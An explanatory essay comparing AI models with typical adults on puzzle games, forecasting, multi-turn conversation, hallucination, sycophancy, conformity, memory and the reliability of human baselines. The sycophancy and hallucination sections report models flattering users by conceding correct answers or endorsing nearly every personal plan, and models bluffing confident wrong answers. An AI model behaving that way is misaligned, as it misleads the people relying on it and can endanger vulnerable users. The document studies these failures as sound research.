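A stricter way to rule out memory is to use a problem nobody has seen before. The ARC-AGI tests, designed by the AI researcher François Chollet, aim to do this with puzzles that need little knowledge. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small video games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player knows which actions are available but not what they do or how to win. *Schema* (2026) explains that players must discover the rules by acting, and that later levels combine those rules in harder ways. The organisers have made 25 games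 public and keep another 110 private for testing.

The score depends on efficiency as well as success. A system gets full credit for completing a level with no more actions than the human baseline. The penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so a system that uses twice as many gets about a quarter of the credit. This makes it hard to get a good score by trying everything.

The human baseline comes from about 500 people who attended 90-minute sessions in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140 for attending, plus $5 for each game they solved. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, each person had one attempt at a game and received the same information as the AI systems. The organisers kept only games that at least two people had beaten, and on that basis they say people can solve 100% of them.

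That doesn't mean a typical person can solve all of them. About ten people tried each game, and the blogger momom2 complains in *momom2's shortform* that the baseline is the median number of actions among those who succeeded. If only three of ten people beat a game, the baseline is the number of actions taken by the middle one of those three, and the other seven aren't counted. On the harder games, a system could therefore outscore the median participant while scoring well below 100%.

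When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under one set-up and 99.9% under another. The organisers found that the model used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. It worked out the rules of each game, wrote them down in its own shorthand and used them to plan. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% by December.

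The two September scores came from different harnesses, the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. With the standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other harness also preserved the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condensed it when it grew too long. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) has a misleading headline, because the extra software supplied memory and the model still had to work out each game. The higher score is the fairer comparison with the people in San Francisco, since they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The gap between the two scores shows how much worse a model can do when it has to depend on its notes.

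People were still much cheaper. The run that scored 99.9% cost nearly $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. In ARC-AGI-2, an older version of the test, the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Yi-Chia Chen's system won that test's first grand prize in December with a score of 91.25%, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). Faisal notes that the previous year's winner had scored 24.03%. Chen built the system for the competition, so its score is weaker evidence about chatbots than Astra's.

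A grid game is very different from a conversation, but both can require learning an unfamiliar system quickly. A listener has to do this when someone explains an unusual family arrangement or the rules of a village council. The games give little reason to think that the best current models are worse at this than most people, though a listener also has to know what to ask.

### Forecasts about the real world

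Forecasting is closer to the open-ended reasoning that people do in conversation. A forecaster can't answer from memory whether a government will fall by March, and a good forecast combines base rates, recent news and judgement about the people involved. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. Agence France-Presse reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that no AI had won it before.

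Metaculus, the forecasting website that runs the cup, also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question from May to August, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

The people in these contests are far from typical. Professional forecasters have good records, and those who enter tournaments for fun probably follow the news more closely than most. Combining ten forecasts also cancels out some individual mistakes, so a single professional might do worse than the team. Bots that tie with such a team would very probably beat the median adult by a wide margin. But their makers built them for forecasting, and an ordinary chatbot may not answer a question about next year's house prices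 as carefully.

### Proofs and unevenness

AI's mathematical results in 2026 show that it can reason at the highest level. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). By early December, mathematicians and AI had between them settled 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems within six months, by the count in djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026). Almost nobody can do work like this, but the same systems may not reason equally well about everything. A proof has strict rules, and a computer can check each step, while a question about soup or a tenancy agreement often leaves the important fact unstated. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*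 (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding problem about networks called the cycle double cover conjecture, couldn't get past the first level of one of the puzzle games under the official settings. The same model solved all six levels when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense it as the game went on.

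## Staying accurate and consistent in long conversations

Long conversations have been a weak point for models, though some weaknesses have shrunk and a few may be no worse than people's. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at a puzzle game when it lost its earlier reasoning. A chatbot can also do badly because its earlier words, including its mistakes, stay in the conversation and influence what it writes next.

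### A question that arrives in pieces

People rarely put everything they want into their first message. To test how models cope with this, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) splits complete instructions across several messages. One is a school maths problem: Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, so how long will it take before he has 60? In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and later messages add the other details one at a time.

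Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but 8 melt every hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. A model that answers before it is given the melting rate will answer 3 hours, and must then abandon that answer.

A second model played the user and chose which piece to reveal next. The researchers simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, on tasks such as writing code, querying a database and summarising documents. On average, the models did 39% worse than when they received the whole instruction at once. GPT-4.1 fell from 92% to 71% on the maths problems and from 93% to 46% on database queries. When the models got all the pieces in a single message, as a list, they did only about 5% worse, so the rewording explains little of the drop.

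The researchers ran each conversation ten times to separate ability from luck. They took the 90th percentile of the scores as a measure of the model's ability, and measured unreliability as the gap between good and bad runs:

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Ability fell by 16%, and unreliability more than doubled, to about 50 points. A model could often still solve the problem, but its success varied greatly between runs. The models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on what they had written. Repeating all the details at the end raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59% to 77%, still well below the 93% it scored with the full instruction.

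Newer models have the same problem to a lesser degree. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team repeated the test on these models, the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li et al., 2026) used the same six kinds of task and found that GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and the much older GPT-4o lost 19.3. In the 2025 results, GPT-4o had lost about 28 points on average across the six tasks. The later test was evidently easier, so comparing Luna's loss with the 2025 figures would exaggerate the progress. Within the later test, Luna's loss was about 30% smaller than GPT-4o's. Neither retest included the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, so how much they lose is unclear.

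Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own replies cause the trouble. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply but the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last one again. Scores rose by only 2.7 points on average, but they rose by 22 points on tasks that involved calling software functions and fell by 13 on programming, where the earlier drafts were apparently useful.

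The loss seems to come largely from learned behaviour rather than a lack of ability, since the same model can solve the same problem when it gets all the facts together. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained five small models to wait or ask when information was missing, then answer as they would have if given everything in one message. On maths problems, the models recovered to between 92% and 100% of their single-message performance. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes more of the loss to models misjudging what the user wants, and reports that rewriting the user's messages recovered much of it. Both results suggest that developers can fix much of the problem without making models more capable.

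Models also do worse on later turns when the questions come from real people, rather than simulated users who reveal one fact per message. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on patients' medical questions and follow-ups. GPT-5's average score fell from 75 on the first question to 59 on the second, and Claude Haiku's fell from 72 to 52. Follow-up questions may be harder, an explanation that Laban and colleagues' method rules out for their own results. In *SCB* (2026), four commercial voice models scored 5 to 25 points lower when they received a spoken problem over several turns than when they received all the pieces together.

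Laban and colleagues didn't test people, so we can't tell whether a typical person would do better. Someone who hears only "How long before Jay's ready?" would probably ask what he still has to do rather than give a number. But people would have to remember the figures, while the earlier messages stay in a model's context.

### Asking before answering

If someone asks what to pack for a trip, a sensible listener asks where they are going. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) tested models on problems with missing information in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. The models noticed that information was missing but underestimated how much, and they stopped asking questions before they knew enough to determine the answer.

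Better questions would solve only part of the problem. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), which used questions about finance, found that answering correctly after the user supplied the missing facts was at least as big an obstacle as knowing when to ask. Training can also go too far. After the first stage of Chen and colleagues' training, models put off answering too often, and users would soon tire of a chatbot that asked many questions before making a simple recommendation.

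A typical person probably does better at this than a language model, though the evidence is thin. People asked better questions than GPT-4 in the veganism experiment, but that model is now old.

### Guessing and admitting ignorance

Most tests of knowledge give zero for both a wrong answer and an admission of not knowing, which rewards guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test that penalises wrong answers but not refusals to answer. The questions cover subjects such as law, health, business and software, and models must answer from memory without searching the web.

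Artificial Analysis, the firm that runs the test, also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions that the model didn't answer correctly. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis put it at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, meaning that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time instead of declining or getting it partly right. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) reports a rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

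A low hallucination rate isn't enough to make a model useful, because a model can achieve one by knowing very little and declining most questions. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, had one of the lowest rates at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2, the most knowledgeable model in the test, had the highest net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, so it answered about 12% wrongly. Its hallucination rate was therefore roughly 57%, because it gave a wrong answer instead of declining on about 12 of every 21 questions it didn't get right.

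Models have nonetheless improved quickly on this test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it, even the best models had net scores only slightly above zero. The firm has since removed questions that became too easy.

Rates from different tests aren't comparable, even when they share a name. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) found that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% later the same day. A 2% rate for one model and a 59% rate for its close successor can't be measures of the same thing.

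The test has no human baseline, so we don't know whether people bluff more or less than models. A typical person would know few of the answers and might admit it, because nobody expects an ordinary adult to know case law. But the same person might bluff about nutrition or politics. A fair comparison would need questions people feel they should be able to answer.

### Agreeing with the user

Developers train chatbots partly on human approval, and people tend to approve of agreement. Suppose a user insists on a wrong date and a model drafts two replies, one correcting the user and one apologising. If raters prefer the apology even slightly more often, training makes similar apologies more likely in other conversations. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work showing that training amplifies agreement whenever the ratings favour it.

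This may not be the only cause. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an early study in which large models already agreed with users' opinions after pre-training, and training on human feedback made no difference. More recent work found that models became more likely to give in when challenged mainly during training on people's preferences. The findings differ partly because researchers measure sycophancy in different ways.

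Researchers often test consistency by asking a model a question with a known answer and then objecting to its reply. In earlier studies, asking "Are you sure?" made chatbots abandon a correct answer on 10% to 80% of questions, depending on the model and the wording.

Yang and colleagues tested eight newer models on 200 questions with their reasoning modes switched off. After the first answer, a scripted user pushed a particular answer three times, more firmly each time. The table shows how often the models had adopted that answer by the end, excluding conversations in which they agreed with it from the start.

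| What the user pushed | Conversations in which the model gave in |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer to a simple factual question | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle, which one clue disproves | 6.4% |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle, which takes 4 to 16 clues to disprove | 29.7% |
| An exact figure for something unknowable | 8.0% |
| One side of a disputed policy | 13.1% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

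Models now hold firm on simple facts. On the hard puzzles, they gave in 35.5% of the time when they couldn't solve them but only 3.5% of the time when they could. With maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna solved almost all the hard puzzles and never gave in on any of them. Much of what looked like flattery was therefore closer to deference, and a person who can't solve a puzzle also has some reason to trust a confident friend.

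That explanation doesn't apply to every model. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026), the older Qwen 2.5 32B gave in to 52% of challenges about medical diagnoses, and to 49% of those where it had been certain of its answer.

The 77% for personal choices is harder to judge, because there is no correct answer to defend and adults who have made up their minds may want support rather than an argument. But the rate ranged from 39% for Grok 4.3 to 99.5% for Gemini 3 Flash, so it reflects how developers train the models rather than simple good manners. Reasoning reduced Claude Sonnet 5's rate from 44% to 25% but left GPT-5.6 Luna's at about 90%. A model that endorses nearly every plan is a poor adviser and could be dangerous to someone who is deluded.

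### Standing alone against a group

The best-known evidence that people give in to group pressure comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch. In the 1950s, he asked people which of three lines matched another, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. A recent replication, *The power of social influence*, found that people gave wrong answers 33% of the time, or 25% when the researchers paid them for accuracy. With political opinions, they conformed 38% of the time. But about a quarter of Asch's participants never conformed, as *Manufacturing Pessimism* points out.

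*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 freely downloadable models by showing them the wrong answers of seven supposed participants. The questions included a written version of Asch's line-comparison task as well as science and logic problems. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time, and 6.7% when they reasoned first. Asch found that one ally who gave the right answer cut people's conformity from about 32% to 5.5%, but an ally from the same group as the majority made no difference to the models.

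More advanced models follow a group when its answer is plausible. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) had six models, including versions of GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and Gemini 4, fill in missing words in sentences, such as one describing a plain-looking soup as surprisingly ____. The models then chose between two words, first alone and then after reading that ten others had all picked the model's less preferred word. Models chose the group's word 49 percentage points more often than they had alone if they sometimes wrote that word themselves, 30 points more often if it was a close alternative they had never written, and no more often if it had a very different meaning.

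When several words fit, it is reasonable to give some weight to the ones others chose. But Rajasekaran and Vasileiou warn that someone could lead a model away from its own judgement through small, plausible steps, and a long conversation allows many of them.

On clear facts, current models probably give in to pressure less often than a typical person. The comparison is rough, because Asch's participants had to contradict a group of strangers sitting beside them, which differs from resisting one insistent user. Models may also recognise a famous experiment. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that models almost never followed a wrong majority on an unambiguous task unless the prompt named the experiment. We don't know whether people endorse a friend's doubtful plans more or less often than models endorse a user's.

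### Remembering people

Talking with a user doesn't change a model's weights, so a chatbot depends on software to remember earlier conversations. The software saves notes or searches old messages, then adds the results to the text the model reads. It may also condense the earlier parts of a very long conversation to save space.

*MIRAGE* (2026) tested how well models used evidence from a user's history as the conversation grew and the software condensed it. GPT-5 was nearly stable, with a retention score of 94%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 74%. Claude's errors increasingly involved mistaking where information had come from. In a conversation, that could mean attributing a sister's allergy to the user.

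Saved notes are also a limited form of learning. GPT-6 Astra did much worse at the puzzle games when it had only its notes. A friend who hears about someone's divorce every week gradually learns which questions help and which hurt, without writing down a rule. A typical person is still better than a model at getting to know someone this way. Models are better at exact recall, since a search of stored messages can quickly find a conversation from last March that few people could quote.

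### What a ten-minute chat leaves out

Most comparisons of chatbots with people consist of one short conversation, so they can't reveal a failure to remember someone the following week. The loss from scattered information can appear as early as the second message, since Laban and colleagues found it even when they split instructions into just two pieces. But it appears only when the right answer depends on a later detail, and a conversation about whether Britain should keep its monarchy has no right answer of that kind. The persuasion contest also left little room for sycophancy, because the researchers told the models which side to argue.

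Bluffing happens in short conversations too, but it is hard to notice because an invented fact reads just like a real one. Listeners in the contest barely reacted to inaccuracy. Someone who receives a confident packing list may likewise not notice that the chatbot never asked where they were going. Sycophancy shows quickly if the user disagrees. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, 84% of the concessions came the first time the user pushed back. But a user who is sincerely mistaken will take the concession as proof that they were right.

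## How far comparisons with people can be trusted

Most of the results so far come from comparisons in which researchers recruit some people, give them and a model a task, and score both. The choice of people, the task, the judges, the model's settings and the meaning of the score can each mislead, and the errors don't all favour the models.

Researchers often take the least care over the human side of the comparison. Romero and colleagues report that a 2025 review of human baselines in AI evaluations, by Wei and colleagues, found small or convenience samples, people and models tested on different questions, and no reporting of uncertainty. In *HumanVQA* (2026), Kang, Wang and colleagues checked 101 reports that introduced tests with questions about images. Of these, 52 gave no human score, and another 28 gave one without saying how many people it came from. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed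 standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, would require developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the developers recruited them and what resources they could use.

### Who stands in for "people"

Many experiments recruit through websites that pay people for online tasks. Of the 12 persuasion comparisons that Hölbling and colleagues pooled, nine used Prolific, two used Amazon's Mechanical Turk and one used Lucid. Even when such a sample matches a country's demographics, it includes only people who choose to fill in surveys for money.

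Using people who read and type for pay can bias a comparison either way. They are probably better at typed tasks than the median adult, which makes models look worse, but they may also have little reason to try hard, which makes models look better. In the replication of Asch's experiment, people gave fewer wrong answers when the researchers paid them for accuracy. In the persuasion contest, laypeople could earn a £10 bonus by finishing in the top tenth, while the tournament winners competed for up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the winners moved opinions by 2.5 points more than the laypeople, though the winners had also qualified by being persuasive.

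Some participants may be passing on a chatbot's words. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin ran a five-minute survey about drones in the summer of 2025 and recorded what participants copied and pasted. From those records and participants' own admissions, they flagged 8% of people on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk as likely chatbot users. The Prolific figure is four people out of 50, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. When they asked another 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, they found no sign that anyone did.

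Other estimates range widely. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that looked for surveys completed entirely by software, whereas Xu and Malkin also counted people who pasted in some of their answers. The study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, but 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for the study and has not let outside researchers use its detection tool, so nobody else can check the result. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey about this problem, nine of 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of it.

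If a share c of the "people" hand in answers as good as the model's, the measured lead shrinks in proportion:

measured lead = (1 − c) × true lead

If 8% of participants use chatbots, as on Prolific, a model's true lead of 10 points would appear as 9.2 points. At Mechanical Turk's 84%, it would appear as only 1.6 points, so a contaminated sample can make a clear advantage look like a tie. But the formula assumes that people copy the chatbot's answers competently. In Xu and Malkin's survey, only 67% of suspected chatbot users passed a simple reading check that current chatbots answered correctly, compared with 91% of everyone else. Many of the suspected users were apparently clicking at random on the questions they answered themselves, which would make people look worse than they are.

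### Tasks that suit one side

A model may score higher on a published test because it saw the test during training. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on a public IQ-style test from Mensa Norway, but 116 on a test that the website TrackingAI had kept unpublished, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. On the usual IQ scale, the choice of test changed o3's apparent rank from above about 99% of people to above about 86%. The two tests may also differ in difficulty, so memory needn't explain the whole 20-point gap.

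Researchers can cause the problem themselves by typing test questions into a commercial chatbot, since the company may then train on them. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites an audit of 255 studies, which found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million test items this way in a single year. Some testing firms now keep more of their questions secret. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave unpublished questions more weight in its overall index of model ability, to stop developers from gaming it. It also dropped a well-known science test whose scores had become too high to be useful.

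The conditions of a test matter as much as the questions. Kang and colleagues had 153 people answer questions about 960 images, and varied whether they saw the image for 80 milliseconds or as long as they liked, and whether they read the question beforehand. Accuracy was 67% when people glimpsed the image and then read the question, and 81% when they read the question first and had unlimited time to look. Of the 20 models tested on the same questions, 13 scored above 67% and only six above 81%. An 80-millisecond limit would be unrealistic for reading an email, but the persuasion contest also put people under time pressure that favours models, by making them compete with one that replied almost instantly.

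Typed chats between strangers also suit models, because a model doesn't have to produce a convincing voice or face, or remember a shared past. Machines were much easier to spot in speech, and models lost accuracy when information arrived over several turns. A comparison without speech or second meetings leaves out some areas where people are probably ahead.

The choice of tasks can work against models too. In a forum post from the GPT-4 era, Ward A argued that people test models only on what people care about, such as whether a model knows that Nairobi is the capital of Kenya. A model learns to predict every word, including the dull ones, and even the early GPT-2 did this better than people. The argument has some force against claims about intelligence in general, but much less in conversation, where the words that matter depend on what the listener needs.

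### Judges who reward length

When judges compare two replies, they may prefer the longer or smoother one even if it is no more useful. This may have helped both ChatGPT in the comparison with doctors and the models in the Liverpool debates. Even a small bias can change a ranking. If judges added 0.3 SD to a model's score for length alone, an exactly average model would appear to outscore 62% of people (Φ(0.3) ≈ 0.62).

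The best measurement of how much speed and length bias ratings comes from the persuasion contest, where ratings of the AI's arguments fell 12 points when its replies were slower and shorter. But the longer replies also contained more facts, and listeners who learned something from them were right to rate them more highly, so not all of that drop is bias.

Knowing that an AI wrote something also affects how people react to it. An AI label made sympathetic replies seem less supportive but made arguments more persuasive. Researchers therefore hide the label, but judges may still recognize the AI's replies from the text, and then the comparison is no longer blind. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected chatbot answers had a median length of 31 words, compared with 12 for the others, and two readers rated them as more polished and more detailed. Copying records and admissions supported the readers'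 suspicions for 80% of the participants they suspected of using a chatbot.

### Old models and weak settings

Experiments take months to run and publish, so better models have often replaced the ones tested by the time readers see the results. Gringras and Salahshoor found 18,574 papers that tested language models between 2022 and early 2026. For about 12,700 of them, they compared the models tested with the best available at the time of testing. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind on an Epoch AI index that combines many tests. That gap is about a third larger than the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about 4 points a year.

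The true lag may be smaller. Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate when most of the experiments took place, and among the 746 papers that stated the date, the median lag was 3.5 points. But authors who report dates may also be more careful about which model they test. Either way, the lag makes AI look weaker, and about half of the papers' abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. The persuasion meta-analysis appeared in December 2025, but the newest model it covered was Claude 3.7, so its finding of a tie was out of date when most people first read it.

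Elicitation, the choice of prompts, tools and settings used to draw out a model's ability, can matter as much as the model's age. Only 21% of the full papers on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was switched on. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine separate settings each reduce a model's performance by 5%, it keeps 63% of that performance (0.95⁹), and if each reduces it by 10%, it keeps 39%. This is an illustration rather than a measurement, because good settings in one area can make up for bad ones in another. They didn't rerun any experiments, so they can't say how many conclusions would change with a better model.

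Careful elicitation can have the opposite effect, producing better results than an ordinary user gets. The persona in the Turing test and the AI comments on Reddit, for example, were each the best of several candidates.

### What an IQ score means for a machine

IQ scores seem to avoid many of these difficulties, because test makers base the scale on the scores of a large sample of people. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 136 on TrackingAI's unpublished test, according to *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site ETtoday. Claude 5 Fable scored 130, and other leading models scored between about 117 and 123. If these scores meant the same for models as for people, GPT-5.6 would outscore about 99% of adults.

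The same model can score differently on different IQ scales. In May 2026, a site called AI IQ put GPT-5.5 at about 136 and two of its rivals slightly above 130, according to VentureBeat (2026). On TrackingAI's unpublished test, no model passed 130 until GPT-5.6 did in July. A person's scores also vary between tests, but psychologists know a great deal about how much and why.

A high score can also come from a program with almost no general ability. In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe reported that a program of about 960 lines had scored above 100 on some IQ tests. It recognised a few common types of question, such as number sequences, and guessed at the rest. Unlike a person with the same score, it could not follow a recipe or explain a joke.

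We can infer more from the score when it is a person's, because people who are better at one mental skill tend to be better at others. Suppose puzzle scores have a correlation of 0.5 with scores on some conversational skill. People 2.4 SDs above average on the puzzles (an IQ of 136) will on average be 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.2 SDs above the mean on the other skill, ahead of about 88% of people. Employers and schools make this kind of inference when they use a test of one thing to predict another.

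To make the same inference about a model, we would need to know that the test measures the same thing in models as in people. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) explains how to check it. Researchers estimate how strongly each question relates to the underlying trait, separately for people and models, and compare the estimates. If they differ, the same score can mean different things in the two groups.

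Personality questionnaires fail this check badly. Most include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and a person who agrees with one usually disagrees with the other. *GYROval* (2026) cites a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 questionnaires. Scores on the two kinds of statement correlated at −0.69 to −0.82 in people but at +0.61 to +0.81 in models, because models that agreed with a statement tended to agree with its opposite too. Habits of answering, such as a tendency to agree, accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models but only 9% to 16% of the variation between people. IQ-style tests probably fare better, because puzzles with right answers leave less room for such habits, but this needs to be checked.

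Models that score well on one test tend to score well on others, and this pattern is even stronger than it is in people. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared 19 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. A single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with the 40% to 60% that psychologists usually find in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reported 75% across 156 models and ten tests. Two earlier studies described in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) found average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73 between tests.

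Much of this pattern may come from progress over time. Newer models are better than older ones at everything, just as older children have bigger feet and spell better than younger ones. Krakauer also notes that developers train on much of the same text and try to do well on the same tests. The single factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among models released from September 2024 onward, when reasoning systems appeared. The drop might mean that models are becoming more specialised, but the second figure is based on only four models.

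Even if two skills were perfectly correlated across models, we couldn't interpret a model's score on one of them as we would a person's. Suppose three models score 110, 120 and 130 on puzzles, and 75, 85 and 95 on noticing that a question lacks a crucial fact, while people average 100 on both. The models' scores on the two skills are perfectly correlated, but every model is above the human average on puzzles and below it on noticing missing facts. The correlation helps us predict which models will do better than others on a skill we haven't tested, but not how any of them will compare with people.

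Real models are uneven in this way, as the riddles and puzzle games showed. *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* (Levytam, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind introduced the test in November 2026 to find out whether models answer simple questions consistently when someone repeats the question or changes it slightly. We would rarely need to test this in a person with an IQ of 136. The model's score of 136 is good evidence that it solves unfamiliar pattern puzzles better than most people, but only weak evidence of how well it listens in a conversation.

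### A fair test of the main claim

A better test would directly measure what share of adults a current model outscores in open-ended typed conversation when neither side can win by writing more.

The human group should be a random sample of all adults, including people with little schooling, whom Burnell and colleagues would leave out. Organisers should lend a device to anyone who lacks one, and pay everyone a fee plus a bonus based on performance. Each person would hold six conversations of about 15 minutes, on tasks that the organisers write for the test and keep secret until it begins. One conversation partner might have a letter from a landlord with an unusual clause. Another might be upset about a sister but say at first only that the weekend was fine, and a third might insist on a wrong date. Two of the conversations would resume a week later to test memory.

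The organisers would need to stop the human participants from using chatbots. Blocking copy and paste isn't enough. When Xu and Malkin tried it, they estimated that at least 27.5% of Mechanical Turk participants still used a chatbot, and 29% gave useless answers. Lending participants a tablet that runs only the test would be safer, but they could still use a phone, so some supervision would help.

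The model would do the same tasks with similar partners, with reasoning switched on and otherwise the settings ordinary users get. Its replies would match people's in average length and delay, as in the second experiment of the persuasion contest. A separate trial without these limits would measure how much users gain in practice from the model's speed and volume.

Three judges would read each conversation without knowing who took part, and rate the speaker's reasoning, accuracy and understanding of the partner. They would also guess whether the speaker was an AI, so the organisers could check whether suspicion affected the ratings. Where a task has a right answer, the partner would take a short quiz afterwards, because a speaker could explain the landlord's letter fluently and still leave the partner misunderstanding the clause.

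The result would be the percentage of people whose average over six conversations is lower than the model's average. This figure has a bias of its own, because six conversations measure a person imperfectly. Bad luck makes some good talkers look poor and good luck does the reverse, which spreads people's scores out and pulls the model's rank towards the middle:

share exceeded = Φ(d√R)

Suppose that real ability accounts for 20% of the variation in people's scores on a single conversation, and luck accounts for the rest. Ability's share rises to 60% when each person's score is averaged over six conversations. A model that is 1 standard deviation of real ability ahead of the average person would appear to outscore 67% of people after one conversation and 78% after six, when the true figure is 84%. If scores follow a bell curve, this luck can't move a model from one side of the median to the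 other, so a finding that the model converses more intelligently than most people is more reliable than an estimate of its exact percentile.

Persuasion would be a poor choice for such a ranking because people differed in persuasiveness by an SD of only about 0.7 points. If individual opinion shifts have an SD of 25 points, as in the earlier example, R for one conversation is 0.7²/25², or less than 0.001. Each person would need more than 1,200 conversations before skill explained as much of the variation in people's averages as luck did.

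The number of people depends on the precision the organisers want. For a share near one half, a simple random sample needs

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / (margin of error)²

which is 1,067 people for a margin of 3 percentage points at 95% confidence. Real samples need more, because some groups answer less often and the organisers have to give their answers extra weight. Pew Research Center (2026) reports a margin of 1.6 points for a survey of 5,119 US adults, where a simple random sample would have had 1.4. At that rate, a margin of 3 points takes about 1,450 people, and a margin of 5 points takes about 520.

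The model's average also has to be precise, because an error in it shifts the model's rank. Under the same assumptions about luck, if the model held only 1,000 conversations, the margin of error would widen from 3 points to almost 5. If it held 8,700, as many as the people did, the margin would be about 3.3 points. A result of 55% would then have an interval from about 52% to 58%, enough to conclude that the model outscores most adults. The whole test would take 17,400 conversations, slightly fewer than Hackenburg and colleagues collected for the persuasion contest.

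## Whether these abilities amount to general intelligence

A model could outscore most adults on such a test and still lack general intelligence, if general intelligence requires abilities that typed conversation never uses. It could also have general intelligence and score below the median, as half of all adults do. People often treat the two questions as one, partly because a well-known argument that AI is already generally intelligent uses conversation as evidence.

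### The argument in *Nature*

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) answers yes. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reached the same conclusion in 2023 from the range of things models could do. Chen and colleagues add a five-step argument about how we judge one another's intelligence.

1. General intelligence is competence that is broad, covering areas such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and reasonably deep in each.
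2. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of every task, a body, human-like workings or superhuman ability.
3. We credit other people with general intelligence because it best explains how they behave, talk and solve problems. We don't look inside their heads to check.
4. Current models behave in ways that would easily earn a person this credit.
5. Unless we have a good reason to treat models differently, we should give them the same credit.

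In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, Vannacci disagrees with the conclusion but fairly summarises the evidence for the fourth step. Models solve new mathematical problems, pass professional exams in different fields, write working code and transfer skills between distant subjects.

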